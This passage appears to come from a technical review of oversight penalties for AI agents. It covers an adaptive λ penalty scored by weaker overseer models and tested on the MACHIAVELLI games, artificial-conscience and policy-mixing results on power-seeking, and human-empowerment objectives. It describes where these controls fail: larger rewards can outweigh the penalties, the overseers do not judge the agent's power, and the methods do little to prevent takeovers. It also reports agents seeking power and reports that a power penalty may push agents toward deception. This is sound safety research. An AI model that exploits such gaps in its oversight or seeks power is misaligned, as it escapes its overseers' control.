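Overman and Bayati use this approach with language models. One model proposes actions and scores how useful they are. Several weaker models, the overseers, also score each action, and the penalty adds up how far their scores differ from those they gave a cautious fallback action. After each step, the system updates the coefficient:

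λ_new = λ_old + η · (loss − target).

The loss is 1 if the action was harmful and 0 otherwise, the target is the rate of harm the designers will accept, and η sets the size of each update. With η = 0.1 and a target of 10%, a harmful action raises λ by 0.09 and a harmless one lowers it by 0.01. The system therefore becomes less strict after a run of harmless actions.

Overman and Bayati prove that the number of harmful actions in n steps is at most

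target · n + (λ_max − λ_start)/η + 1,

where λ_max is the level at which the system always chooses the fallback. It equals the largest advantage in usefulness, per unit of penalty, that any action has over the fallback. If λ starts at 0, η is 0.1 and λ_max is 1, there can be up to 11 harmful actions beyond the target. If the usefulness scores grow tenfold while the penalties stay the same, λ_max becomes 10 and the limit rises to 101. The system can adapt to a larger reward, but it may allow more harm first.

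The system was tested on MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark of text adventure games in which each choice has labels for ethical violations. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played, and five copies of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 acted as overseers. The table shows the results for one game, averaged over ten runs of 100 steps.

| Setting | Violations | Highest λ reached | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the fallback | 0% | (none) | 35.0 |
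| Target of 5% | 6.2% | 0.82 | 39.5 |
| Target of 10% | 10.9% | 0.57 | 49.0 |
| Target of 15% | 12.7% | 0.49 | 55.5 |
| λ fixed at 0 | 21.5% | (none) | 54.0 |

The violation rates came close to the targets, as they did in a separate test with a coding agent that was sometimes told to misbehave. But the overseers judged harm, honesty, autonomy, fairness and trust, not the agent's power. At the 15% target, the agent earned about as much reward as it did with no penalty, so it had little incentive to misbehave in the game.

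The method is also poorly suited to preventing takeovers, because it raises λ only after something has gone wrong. Overman and Bayati say it is less suited to extremely rare catastrophes.

### Power in the MACHIAVELLI games

The MACHIAVELLI benchmark includes a measure of power. Over the course of a game, it adds up an agent's physical energy, money, social influence and influence on other characters' well-being. *Aligning Machiavellian Agents* (Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports this measure for ten of the games.

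Most of their experiments used an agent that learned each game by reinforcement learning and read the text through a small language model. They didn't vary λ. They trained separate classifiers to recognize power-seeking and other unwanted behavior, then drew actions at random from a mixture of the agent's probabilities and a classifier's, with the mixing weight as the classifier's share. In the table, random play has a power score of 100, and each mixture's score is an average over versions that each targeted one kind of behavior.

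| Agent | Points, as a percentage of those available | Power |
|---|---|---|
| Random choices | 12.0 | 100 |
| Trained on reward alone | 29.7 | 164 |
| Trained with a penalty | 27.7 | 106 |
| Mixing weight of 0.5 | 15.6 | 96 |
| Mixing weight of 1 | 11.9 | 88 |

The third row comes from an earlier method called an artificial conscience, which is closer to a power penalty. During training, it subtracts a fixed amount from the estimated value of any action that a classifier flags as immoral, harmful to others or power-seeking. An agent trained this way kept 93% of the points and lost about 90% of its extra power over random play. The mixtures had slightly less power but earned far fewer points. In these games, a penalty could remove most of the extra power with little loss of points.

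The result is weaker evidence about larger rewards. The artificial conscience subtracts the same amount whether an action gains a little power or a lot, so a large enough reward would outweigh it. Mujtaba and colleagues tested only one set of penalty weights. With a mixing weight of 0.5, by contrast, the classifier keeps its half of the decision however large the reward, but the agent's own half may still choose the takeover almost every time.

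They also found that power-seeking, killing and physical harm tended to rise and fall together, while deception and spying tended to move in the opposite direction. They attribute this to the games, which often offer deception or another milder violation as the alternative to violence. Even so, a penalty on power could push an agent toward lying.

The same study tested the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA 2, prompted to choose actions. Adding an ethical instruction to the prompt changed the power score only from 101 to 99. With or without the instruction, the agents earned few more points than random play, so they had little skill for it to restrain.

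### Rewarding human power

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, give the AI the objective of increasing people's power, so there is no separate task reward for a penalty to outweigh. For each goal a person might have, the AI estimates the probability that they could achieve it. It squares these probabilities (or uses another exponent above 1), adds the results and takes the base-2 logarithm of the sum. This measure favors reliable control. With squaring, a person who can choose between two certain outcomes has one bit of power, while a person who can choose only between two coin tosses, with four possible outcomes in all, has zero bits.

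The AI chooses actions at random, with higher-scoring actions more likely. A setting called the degree of maximization determines how strongly it favors them. Heitzig and Potham designed this rule so that only the ratios between scores matter. For example, if two actions score −1 and −2 and the degree is 2, the AI chooses the better one 80% of the time. It would do the same if the scores were −10 and −20, so designers don't need to adjust the setting when all scores change by the same factor.

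*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) considers a constraint that would stop the AI from letting human power fall below its starting level, but warns that this might be impossible to satisfy. It also considers a softer approach, which makes each action's probability proportional to 2^(βs), where β is the degree of maximization and s is the action's score. If β is too low, the AI too often takes actions that reduce human power. If β is too high, the AI too often takes actions that only seem to increase human power, because the world model is wrong or the measure misses some important aspect of power.

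This rule gives the best policy under a KL penalty when the reference policy gives every available action the same probability and β is 1/(degree × log 2), so a degree of 1 corresponds to β ≈ 1.44. The lessons about β therefore apply here, with errors in the power measure in place of errors in the reward. At a degree of 1, if the AI overestimates an action's effect on human power by 20 bits, that action becomes about a million times as likely, relative to the others, as it would be with a correct estimate. The reference policy is also worse than the one in language-model training, because choosing actions at random may be neither useful nor safe.

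Heitzig and Potham tried their approach in a gridworld, without a language-model agent. None of these experiments measures true reward at different values of λ as an agent becomes more capable. Gao and colleagues made that kind of measurement for KL divergence, using two sizes of language model.
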